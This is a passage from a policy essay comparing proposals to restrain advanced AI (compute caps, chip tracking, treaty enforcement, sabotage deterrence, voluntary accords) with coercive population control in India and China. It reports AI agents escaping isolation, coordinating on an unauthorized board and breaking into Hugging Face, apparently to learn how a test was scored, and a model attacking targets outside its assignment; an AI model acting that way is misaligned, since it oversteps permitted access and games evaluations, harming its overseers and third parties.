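| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from authorized exceptions such as medical technology |
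| More than 10^23, to retrain an existing model | Forbidden |

The upper limit on training compute is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model, released in 2024. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit by 2025.

Governments would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to move their chips into a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would come near the limit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Inspectors might check that use with cameras, electricity measurements or devices built into the chips. If they could not verify how chips were being used, those chips would have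 to stay off.

The number 16 comes from the time that a cheat would need. A training run of *C* operations on *n* chips takes

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *v* × *u*),

where *v* is the speed of one chip and *u* the share of that speed the run actually achieves. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Sixteen of them at half speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

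Those two years would shrink quickly if researchers kept improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, developers would need only 1/81 as much, and 16 unmonitored chips could do in nine days what had taken two years. Eventually an ordinary computer would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor people's own computers and think it would be wrong to try.

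They therefore want to stop the research instead. The coalition could ban work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that avoid monitored facilities, and on faster AI chips. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for narrow purposes such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. The coalition would watch and restrict a much smaller group instead of watching everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

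### What protects researchers and everyone else

Most people could still use existing AI services, own ordinary computers and train small models without permission. But the Director-General could immediately lower the compute limits or extend the research bans if he saw a security risk. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved them. Chip inspections could also expose the private data of people who use AI services. Scher and colleagues want narrow, secure inspection methods but leave most of the details to later negotiations.

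Under the agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview a researcher who had worked on a newly banned topic, and the authorities could keep track of where she worked. Auditors from both countries could have desks at her laboratory. Her own government would set penalties for breaking the ban. These would have to be proportionate, though according to the commentary they may need to be severe. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

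She would have some protections. Her government could send someone to watch over the interview, and she could ask the coalition whether a project was allowed. Inspectors would have to keep as much of what they learned confidential as possible. The commentary also suggests that payments could help AI researchers who lose their jobs, and cites a 1990s programme that paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

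The draft gives much stronger protection to people who report violations. Employers could not punish them or hold them to secrecy agreements, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. But the draft provides no appeal for a researcher whose work an official has wrongly classified as dangerous. Only governments can bring disputes under its rules, so she would have to rely on her own country's courts, if they agreed to hear her case.

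Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison matters most if someone manages to control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely on the present course. They mention shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards against abuse at home, but do not develop them.

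### Inspections, strikes and leaving

A member state that suspected another of cheating could ask for a short-notice inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. It would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

Under the draft, a state that found credible evidence of forbidden work would first try sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations, except in emergencies. It could then turn to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres or equipment. The state would have to limit harm to civilians, say publicly what would make it stop, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Any unauthorized training run over the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose, so a company's carelessness could expose its country to these measures.

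The attacking state would not need permission in advance. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the Council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. It therefore could not find an American strike unnecessary unless the United States agreed. The same rule lets either country block an inspection on its own territory, although the other could still monitor it with satellites and spies.

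*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, spreads this power more widely by creating a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. The council decides most questions by simple majority. A small country would be safer under this version, but Scher and colleagues think an agreement has to reflect who holds power over AI. MIRI's 2026 summary kept the same compute limits and said that the council might never have more than two members.

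A state could leave the agreement only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues could not readily find conditions this strict in earlier treaties. The agreement has no end date, but they suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, if the United States and China both agree that this has happened.

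### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a plan modelled on nuclear deterrence that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack the data centres. Knowing this, each state would have less reason to race.

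The three thought that states would probably behave this way in any case and wanted to make it less dangerous. They proposed that governments tell one another what would provoke an attack, put large data centres far from cities and find ways to inspect each other's projects.

A powerful state is unlikely to do nothing while a rival gains permanent control over it, but it may not know when to act. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everybody can tell when a bomb has gone off. An AI project advances gradually, so a rival would have to judge from intelligence reports how close the project was to giving its owner that control. If it misjudged, it might attack a harmless project or wait too long. Fear of sabotage would also give every state a reason to hide its data centres, which would make those judgements less accurate.

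The attacker alone would decide whether its attack was justified. The MIRI draft has the same weakness when the attacker is the United States or China, but it sets limits and requires a public explanation. Under deterrence, a state holds back mainly because it fears its rival's response. Deterrence also protects against misaligned AI only indirectly. It could delay a dangerous project, but two rivals that each felt safe from attack might both carry on.

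### Evaluators, audits and a slower pace

The proposals that AI companies backed in 2026 involve no military force. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

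On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

A company that refuses these measures loses nothing except perhaps some of its reputation, so companies can easily accept them and later abandon them. An invited evaluator can report a danger but can't stop a training run unless the company has granted that power. Coordinated pacing could put more pressure on outsiders. If the largest companies agreed to slow down and then persuaded governments to bind everyone, smaller rivals would have to obey rules they had no part in writing.

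Outside inspectors could work inside AI laboratories under very different rules. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, whereas the auditors in the MIRI draft would represent two governments that could have the laboratory closed.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who comes under pressure | Who applies it | On what authority | Can it be undone? | Who checks those in charge? |
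|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's worn monitors (a thought experiment) | Everyone | Police | Laws he does not spell out | In principle, but a despot could keep the system | Supervisors and software; perhaps several parties who must all agree |
| Yudkowsky's ban | AI companies, chip owners and states outside the treaty | Allied governments | A treaty, backed by military power | The ban can, deaths from a strike cannot | Left to the treaty |
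| The agreement by Scher and colleagues | AI companies, owners of large clusters, some researchers and every state | National agencies, inspectors and member states | A treaty, national laws and the right of self-defence | The limits can, if the United States and China both agree; deaths cannot | A council on which either country can block a decision |
| Deterrence through sabotage | A rival state and the people who work on its AI | Any state able to do it | Its own view of its security | Damaged computers can, a war cannot | Nobody outside that state |
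| Embedded evaluators and coordinated pacing | Companies that agree to take part | The companies themselves | Consent | Yes | Depends on the terms |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The companies and their auditors | A voluntary promise | Yes | Company boards and an official whom Trump said he would name |

Far more people have publicly expressed alarm about AI than have publicly supported the severe measures. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Hundreds of experts signed a statement that year calling the risk of extinction a global priority. A statement released in October 2025, which went on to gather more than 100,000 signatures, called for a ban on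 superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Neither statement mentioned airstrikes or limits on research, so signing one is weak evidence of how a person would want a ban enforced.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Well-connected people wrote the deterrence plan, but that does not make it official policy, and a government that planned such sabotage would probably keep it secret. The voluntary measures have the most support within the industry, though Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that a general slowdown was unnecessary. Trump said the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

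MIRI has sketched how governments might move from mild steps to strict ones. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack vital infrastructure and begin tracking chips within their own borders. Next they would open direct lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. A government could support the early steps and refuse the later ones, but its records of chips and training runs would by then make a ban much easier to enforce.

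## Whether the comparison with AI risk holds

Within days of Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in March 2023 for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, compared him to Paul Ehrlich. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with Ehrlich's prediction from half a century earlier that the end would come sometime in the next fifteen years, which readers might mistake for a statement by Yudkowsky.

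### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky

The essay compares Ehrlich's and Yudkowsky's policies as well as their forecasts. It claims that many well-meaning people adopted Ehrlich's ideas, including the governments of India and China, and that this led to forced sterilization and the one-child policy. It says there are "grim echoes" of this in Yudkowsky's wish to track every AI chip and destroy rogue data centres.

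This gives Ehrlich too much credit, since both governments had their own reasons to limit births. A weaker claim that is easier to defend is that alarm about AI could make it look respectable for a government to watch its citizens or sabotage a rival, as alarm about population did for India's sterilization campaign. A forecast can have this effect even if it turns out to be wrong. Demsas says that the policies Ehrlich wanted were adopted even though the mass starvation he predicted never came.

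Other critics made the comparison in 2026. *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, in Faster, Please!, noted that Ehrlich appeared on The Tonight Show about twenty times between 1968 and 1981, and asked readers to imagine Yudkowsky with that kind of audience. In September, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, in Issues & Insights, compared Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve with a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

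Lists like this are a good reason to distrust confident experts, but they include only predictions that failed. Scientists also correctly warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. And nobody would be left to add a correct forecast of human extinction to any list. Ehrlich was wrong mainly because he underestimated how much food farmers could grow and how far families would shrink, and neither mistake is evidence about AI.

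Pessimists Archive asks a fair question, borrowed from Ehrlich's former supporter Stewart Brand: how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster admits that his reasons were wrong? Ehrlich gave dates, so everyone could see that his forecasts had failed. The nearest thing to a date that the essay finds in Yudkowsky is a remark that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They will reach that age around 2028, but their survival would not prove the remark wrong, because it gave them a fair chance of surviving.

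The two men also asked for different things. Ehrlich wanted Washington to help sterilize Indian fathers, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI want limits on companies, chips and training runs. An inspector can shut down a data centre without touching anyone, whereas officials had to operate on people to meet a sterilization target. Yudkowsky also wants governments to use force only under published law, though China's one-child limit eventually became law too.

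### Acts and beliefs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks whether an atrocity should discredit the ideas behind it. Most of the essay is a dialogue about eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who promoted it, wanted voluntary measures. Americans who took up his ideas sterilized between 60,000 and 150,000 people. One of them was Carrie Buck, who was sterilized for a supposed mental disability although she had made the honour roll at school. Adraste, one of the dialogue's two characters, concludes that it is better not to think about eugenics at all.

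Alexander replies that hardly anybody treats environmentalism this way, though Ehrlich openly endorsed coercion and India sterilized millions. Ehrlich still won two of the richest prizes in science and scholarship in 1990, and the Royal Society elected him in 2012. Alexander exaggerates foreigners' role in India, for example by claiming on weak evidence that the World Bank made its support conditional on more sterilizations. But his conclusion doesn't depend on how large that role was.

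He has the other character, Beroe, state the conclusion, and says that he agrees with it. Beroe argues that past atrocities cast "deontological shadows", meaning that they give us reason to avoid similar acts even when those acts seem likely to do good. But they should rarely give us reason to avoid similar speech or beliefs, because a society that bans opinions can no longer correct its mistakes.

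On this view, what happened in India and China is a good reason to refuse any plan that gives officials quotas for using force on people, but not to tell anyone to stop warning about AI. Alexander's conclusion also counts against the part of MIRI's draft treaty that would stop scientists from publishing or teaching some kinds of AI research. MIRI could answer that this research is dangerous in itself, like instructions for a weapon. But some of the scientists the treaty would silence are the people most likely to discover that the danger is smaller than MIRI thinks.

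### The evidence for each forecast

Anyone could check the famine forecasts against each year's harvest, and by 1971 India was growing far more grain than the forecasters had thought possible. There is no comparable annual figure for checking forecasts of AI risk. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, so forecasters have to infer what much stronger systems might do from how present ones behave.

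The most alarming evidence of 2026 came in July, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

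The break-in shows that a leading developer can lose control of hundreds of agents, that the agents can then cooperate on something the developer did not want, and that the developer may not notice for a week. Anyone who assumed that developers could always contain their systems should now think a catastrophe more likely. But the agents were already working on a hacking exercise, METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. To wipe out humanity, an AI would also have to pursue a goal that required doing so, defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and command far more physical power than these agents had. The break-in gives almost no evidence about whether any of that will happen.

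Other evidence is mixed. In September, The Next Web reported British government tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6 percent for an older model. But in July, Kirgis and colleagues described two trials in which AI agents did all the engineering for a research project. The scientists whose questions the agents were working on rejected both results. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in the spring gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals at almost all desk work, assuming it arrives this century.

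Pinker (2026), who has doubted AI extinction scenarios since 2018, writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. This is a more modest forecast than Ehrlich's claim that nothing could prevent the famines. It is also harder to test, because if everyone survives, that will fit Alexander's view that survival was the likelier outcome.

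### Speed, milder measures and enforcement

Because of population momentum, even ruthless birth control could do little about a famine five years away. A ban on AI training could work much faster, since cutting the power to a data centre stops its computing. A short deadline is therefore an argument for force in the case of AI, although it was an argument against coercive population control. A short deadline also leaves less time to find out whether the forecast is right.

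Voluntary family planning often succeeded because parents had their own reasons to want fewer children. AI companies have weaker reasons to hold back. Hardin's pasture describes them better than it describes families, because a company that builds a stronger model keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. If it stops, its rivals may carry on. Even so, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved its next model after internal safety tests.

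Others, such as Lind (2026) in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argue that governments need only modify existing laws. Lind cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who points out that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. This approach would deal with many harms, probably including break-ins, but courts mostly act after the harm is done, which would be too late in the case of extinction. Inspections and binding limits on training would go further than Lind proposes without resorting to airstrikes. Governments have hardly tried these measures, so nobody can yet claim that they are too slow.

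Limits on AI would probably be easier to enforce at home than limits on births were, because officials would find a large data centre more easily than a hidden pregnancy, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Enforcing an AI ban on other countries would probably be far more dangerous than China's enforcement of birth limits on villagers, because a country that resisted might have nuclear weapons.

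### The decision rule with numbers

Judged by consequences alone, force is better than a milder policy only if *p* × *r* × *D* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the extra share of it that force prevents, *D* is its size, and *C* is the harm that force does.

Suppose an Indian official in 1976 was certain that the 1981 harvest would fall 5 percent short and that 10 million people would die. Suppose also that the sterilization campaign prevented two million births by then. Small children eat perhaps half as much as the average person, so this would free enough food for a million people. In a country of nearly 700 million, that is about 0.15 percent of the food supply, or 3 percent of the shortfall. If deaths fell in proportion, *r* would be 0.03 and the campaign would save 300,000 lives.

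The official might think that worth several million forced operations. But he has compared force with doing nothing, and the rule requires a comparison with a milder policy. India had 17 million tons of grain in store that year. A shortfall of five percent of its record 121-million-ton harvest would have been about 6 million tons, so the government could have covered it nearly three times over from its stores. That would have left no deaths for sterilization to prevent, so *r* is zero, and the certainty and severity of the famine don't affect the result.

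Human extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, which makes the calculation very different. The values of *r* below are invented because nobody knows the real value.

| Probability of extinction | Extra share that force prevents | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 8.3 billion | 166 million |
| 1 in 5 | 1% | 8.3 billion | 17 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.3 billion | 83,000 |
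| 1 in a million | 1% | 100 trillion, counting future people | 1 million |
| 1 in 5 | −1% (force makes extinction likelier) | 8.3 billion | −17 million |

With Alexander's lower estimate and an *r* of 10 percent, the rule would permit a war that killed 100 million people. Some philosophers also count everyone who would never be born. On their view, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could justify killing hundreds of thousands of people.

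The last row is just as important, because force could make extinction more likely, for instance by driving AI projects into secret military laboratories that no outsider could inspect. When *D* is this large, *C* hardly matters and the answer depends on whether *r* is slightly above or below zero. People who already favour force will tend to guess that it is above. The rule is useful for rejecting force where a milder policy would do the job, as in India. I would not trust anyone who used it to justify a war over AI, and Alexander's reason for avoiding whole categories of act applies especially strongly here.

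### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Some technology executives and investors quickly accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

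Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege that he was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning" that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an earlier online post, "A Eulogy for Man", in which he described a warrior willing to kill for his ideas and asked readers to follow the warrior's spirit.

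He has pleaded not guilty to state charges including attempted murder, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

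People disagree about his connection to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. Some commentators called him one of its activists. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) replies that he had only joined its public chat server, about two years earlier, and posted 34 messages. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes one from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI says that none of the 34 explicitly called for violence and that a moderator warned him about one. If PauseAI's account is accurate, he followed the group's discussions but was not a member of the organization.

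If the allegations are true, fear of extinction gave him a reason to attack and a target. Illness may also have been a cause. Courthouse News reports that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist that February, and a person can be both psychotic and influenced by what he reads. One case cannot show how often alarm leads to violence. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and very few people have attacked anyone over AI. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* counts a reported shooting outside Altman's home two days later as part of the same wave, but the motives may have differed.

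The main groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Condemning a crime is easy, but the protest group StopAI had already done more than that. In November 2025, its members could not find a colleague who they feared might be dangerous, and they alerted the security staff of the major AI companies, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

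The attack also reopened the argument about Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on data centres. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (Shapira, 2026), the podcaster Liron Shapira argues that every strict treaty implies force against those who break it, so proposing one is not a call for violence. His guest, the engineer John Alioto, answers that Yudkowsky would also bomb countries that never signed, and that people work in data centres. Alioto is right that Shapira's defence is much weaker for countries outside the treaty. But proposing that states openly use force is still very different from telling a reader to attack someone's house.

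The firebombing is a poor parallel to what happened in India and China. Officials with budgets, targets and police, rather than lone believers, sterilized eight million people. A fair test of the analogy would therefore look at how governments respond to alarm about AI.

### Who pays, what can be undone and who agreed

Most of the harm from population control fell on poor people, who could do little to resist. AI companies have lawyers, lobbyists and a lot of money, so a government would find it much harder to mistreat them quietly. Enforcement could still hurt people with less power, such as a technician in a foreign data centre. Pessimists Archive adds that slowing AI would kill people whom new drugs might have saved. To limit that harm, MIRI's draft would allow AI built for medical research, but some patients would probably still die waiting, and nobody could say which ones.

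Many of the people sterilized in 1976 could never have another child. A government can lift a ban on AI training, but it can't bring back people killed in an airstrike. Extinction would be more final than sterilization or those deaths. Because a pause in training can be reversed, it makes sense to accept one on much weaker evidence than would justify an attack. A pause could still outlast its purpose, as China's one-child limit did when it stayed in place for 25 years after fertility had fallen below replacement.

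Leaving companies alone also imposes risks on other people. Ehrlich made a similar argument about births in a 2015 remark that Astral Codex Ten quotes, comparing letting women have as many babies as they want to letting people throw garbage into a neighbour's yard. Like Hardin's pasture, the comparison fits AI better than families. If the warnings are right, a company that trains a superintelligence could kill billions of people who never bought its products or agreed to the risk.

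This isn't coercion in the usual sense, since the company isn't forcing anyone to do anything. But governments routinely stop people from exposing others to serious danger without their consent, which is one reason they license nuclear power stations. Enforcement is open to the same objection, because it could also endanger people who haven't consented. If other countries bombed a North Korean data centre, as Yudkowsky would want as a last resort, families in Seoul would be among those most exposed to retaliation, whether or not they shared his forecast.

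## Safeguards the population case suggests

The Indian and Chinese governments both did enormous harm through coercive population control, but Indians had a chance to vote theirs out. India's sterilization campaign peaked in September 1976 and was over by the following March, while China kept its one-child limit for 35 years.

### What stopped the campaign in India

The election of March 1977 did the most to end the coercion, though Indira Gandhi could have waited until 1978 because Parliament had twice extended its own term by a year. A common explanation is that she expected to win because she had jailed or silenced the people who might have told her otherwise. If so, censorship helped end the Emergency by misleading the government that imposed it. If Gulhati is right that the government had already given up on compulsion, the election only completed a change that was already under way.

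The courts failed to protect people at the crucial moment. On 28 April 1976, twelve days after Karan Singh announced his population policy, the Supreme Court ruled four to one that people detained under the Emergency could not ask a judge to release them, even if their detention was illegal. The government later passed over the dissenting judge, H. R. Khanna, for chief justice. The case was not about sterilization, but it meant that villagers whom the police had rounded up could expect little help from the courts.

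Newspapers could not report the abuses freely until censorship ended in January 1977, after people had been sterilized but before voters went to the polls.

In 2005 Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught lawyer in China, collected accounts of forced abortions and sterilizations around the city of Linyi and tried to sue the officials. The central government admitted that some officials had broken the law and removed several of them, but the next year a local court sentenced Chen to more than four years in prison. The government could discipline local officials without letting anyone challenge the birth limit itself.

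Two countries are a small sample, and elections are neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping abuse. Peru dropped its sterilization quotas in 1998 without a change of president, after the ombudsman and women's groups exposed them. American states sterilized people for decades while holding regular elections, and in 1927 the Supreme Court approved the sterilization of Carrie Buck. Most American voters had no reason to fear being sterilized themselves, unlike millions of men in northern India. Even in India, voters ended the mass round-ups but not the sterilization targets, which later applied mainly to women.

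This is a problem for any plan to enforce an AI ban abroad. People living near a North Korean data centre could not vote against an American president who bombed it.

### Seven safeguards

Each safeguard below addresses a failure in the population case. The last column mostly covers the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the most detailed of the AI proposals.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | Do the AI proposals include it? |
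|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and the Paddocks treated famine as certain | Independent review of the forecast | Partly: outside evaluators could test AI models, but the draft takes the danger as its premise |
| Song Jian's model ignored how villagers would respond | Separate review of the remedy | No, except that a council would review a military strike afterwards |
| China's leaders dismissed a two-child limit | Proof that milder means are not enough | Partly: the draft puts sanctions before force, except in emergencies |
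| Bihar's health workers could lose their jobs for missing quotas | No numerical targets backed by penalties | None of the proposals sets such targets |
| Ehrlich wanted Washington to help sterilize Indian fathers who had no say | A voice for those who bear the cost | Barely: researchers have no appeal, and small countries have no vote on the council |
| China kept its limit long after fertility fell below replacement | An expiry date and conditions for stopping | Conditions, but no date |
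| China never counted its forced abortions | A public count of harms | No: an attacker must explain itself but need not count the dead |

Different people should review the forecast and the remedy. AI researchers can judge how dangerous a system might become, but they have no special knowledge of whether airstrikes would stop projects to build it or drive them into hiding. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on risks on behalf of about 30 governments and leaves policy recommendations to others, but no comparable body examines the remedies.

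The Cairo agreement's rule against quotas for health workers, if applied to AI, would still allow a cap on the size of training runs. A cap gives an inspector no reason to invent violations, but he would have one if his ministry told him to seize 500 illegal chips a month or lose his job.

Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting their proposed ban might require a long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They add that leaders might want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. Each condition is sensible, but together they could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If the ban had a fixed term, governments would have to defend it each time they renewed it, though companies might stockpile chips and wait for it to expire.

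### Making the next emergency harder to declare

The Indian government elected in 1977 rewrote the constitution's emergency powers. Its law minister, Shanti Bhushan, told the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha, 1978) that an emergency had until then needed only a bare majority and could continue indefinitely. Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Forty-Fourth Amendment)* (1978) contains the main changes.

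| | In 1975 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds within the country | "Internal disturbance" | "Armed rebellion" |
| Who must agree first | In practice, the prime minister alone | The whole cabinet, in writing |
| Approval by parliament | Bare majority of both houses within two months | Within one month, by more than half of all members and two-thirds of those voting, in both houses |
| Duration | No limit | Six months, renewable by the same vote |
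| Ending it | Left to the government | The lower house can end it by simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days |
| Going to court | The government could block claims about any fundamental right | It cannot block claims about life and personal liberty |

The amendment also protected newspapers that printed accurate reports of parliament.

The two-thirds rule would probably not have stopped Indira Gandhi. Her party had won just over two-thirds of the seats in the lower house in 1971, and in 1976 the same parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment, which needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. The narrower grounds and the protection for the courts would have hindered her more.

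The amendment did not address sterilization targets, and the central government kept the power over population control it had gained in 1976. Bhushan's bill would also have required a referendum before parliament could take away basic rights, but the upper house removed that clause. Another provision reduced the limit on detention without review by judges from three months to two, but the government left it out when it brought the rest of the *Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment) Act, 1978* into force the following year.

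### The Siracusa Principles

The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985) set out when a government may restrict the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on those rights. They came from a 1984 meeting of 31 experts in international law in Siracusa, Italy, which the International Commission of Jurists co-sponsored. The principles are influential but not binding.

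Under the principles, a government that limits a right must show that the limit is necessary and proportionate, use the least restrictive means that will work, and allow people to challenge the limit. A government may suspend a right only when a danger threatens the life of the nation and ordinary limits are not enough. Its own judgement of what the emergency requires is not final, and afterwards it must compensate people who suffered injustice.

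India's campaign would have failed this test. Karan Singh justified it mainly on the grounds of poverty, and under the principles, economic difficulties alone are not an emergency. Governments may not suspend the ban on cruel or degrading treatment even to save the nation, and human rights bodies now apply that ban to forced sterilization. So even a correct famine forecast would not have made the campaign lawful under the covenant. But India joined the covenant only in 1979, after the campaign, and China has signed it without ratifying it.

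The principles forbid emergency measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". This is awkward for people who fear superintelligence, because a government might be unable to show that the danger was imminent until it was too late to act. It could still license data centres without declaring an emergency, since the covenant contains no right to own chips or train AI. A ban on publishing AI research would limit free expression, so a government would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work and let researchers challenge the ban.

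### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergencies should become harder to extend the longer they last. Under his plan, a president or prime minister could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

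Under Ackerman's proposal, a small minority of legislators could eventually end an emergency by refusing to extend it. He expected leaders to use their powers more carefully if they would soon need their opponents' votes. Legislators afraid of looking weak could support the first extension and oppose a later one. In The American Prospect, he wrote that he was not committed to the exact percentages of votes required. He also wanted full compensation for innocent people the government detained.

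If India had used this rule in 1975, with two months for the first extension and every seat counted, including those of jailed members, the Emergency would have expired before the sterilization drive began. Indira Gandhi's party held about 68 percent of the lower house, enough to extend the Emergency on its own until about November. With the Communist Party of India, which supported her, it would have had more than 70 percent, enough to extend it until about January 1976. This assumes that Gandhi, who was willing to jail her opponents, would have obeyed the rule.

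Ackerman's plan suits short emergencies. A halt to AI development that needed 80 percent support every two months would probably collapse within a year, even if the danger were real. Requiring rising majorities makes more sense for exceptional powers, such as seizing chips without a hearing. Legislatures could set lasting limits on training through ordinary laws with longer terms.

### One confident government

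Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Imagine that any of them could destroy a foreign data centre, and that doing so would in fact make everyone worse off. Each government studies the evidence honestly but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − 0.9^9 = 0.61,

or 61 percent. If five of the nine had to agree, it would be less than 0.1 percent.

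Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. When each member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The paper advises people in this position to share evidence, to ask why others with good judgement have held back, and, if they still disagree, to leave the decision to the group or to an existing institution. People who defer in this way can still argue that the group is wrong.

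The plan for deterrence through sabotage goes against this advice, since any capable state could attack on its own judgement. But the unilateralist's curse also applies to companies. If ten of them can build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger will go first, which is a good argument for deciding together whether anyone should build it. Bostrom and colleagues add that the reverse problem arises when any one member of a group can block something useful. A worldwide ban has this weakness, because a single country that wrongly thinks superintelligence is safe can block it.

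Requiring several governments to agree helps much less if they all rely on the same information. Five governments that read one faulty intelligence report can all make the same mistake.

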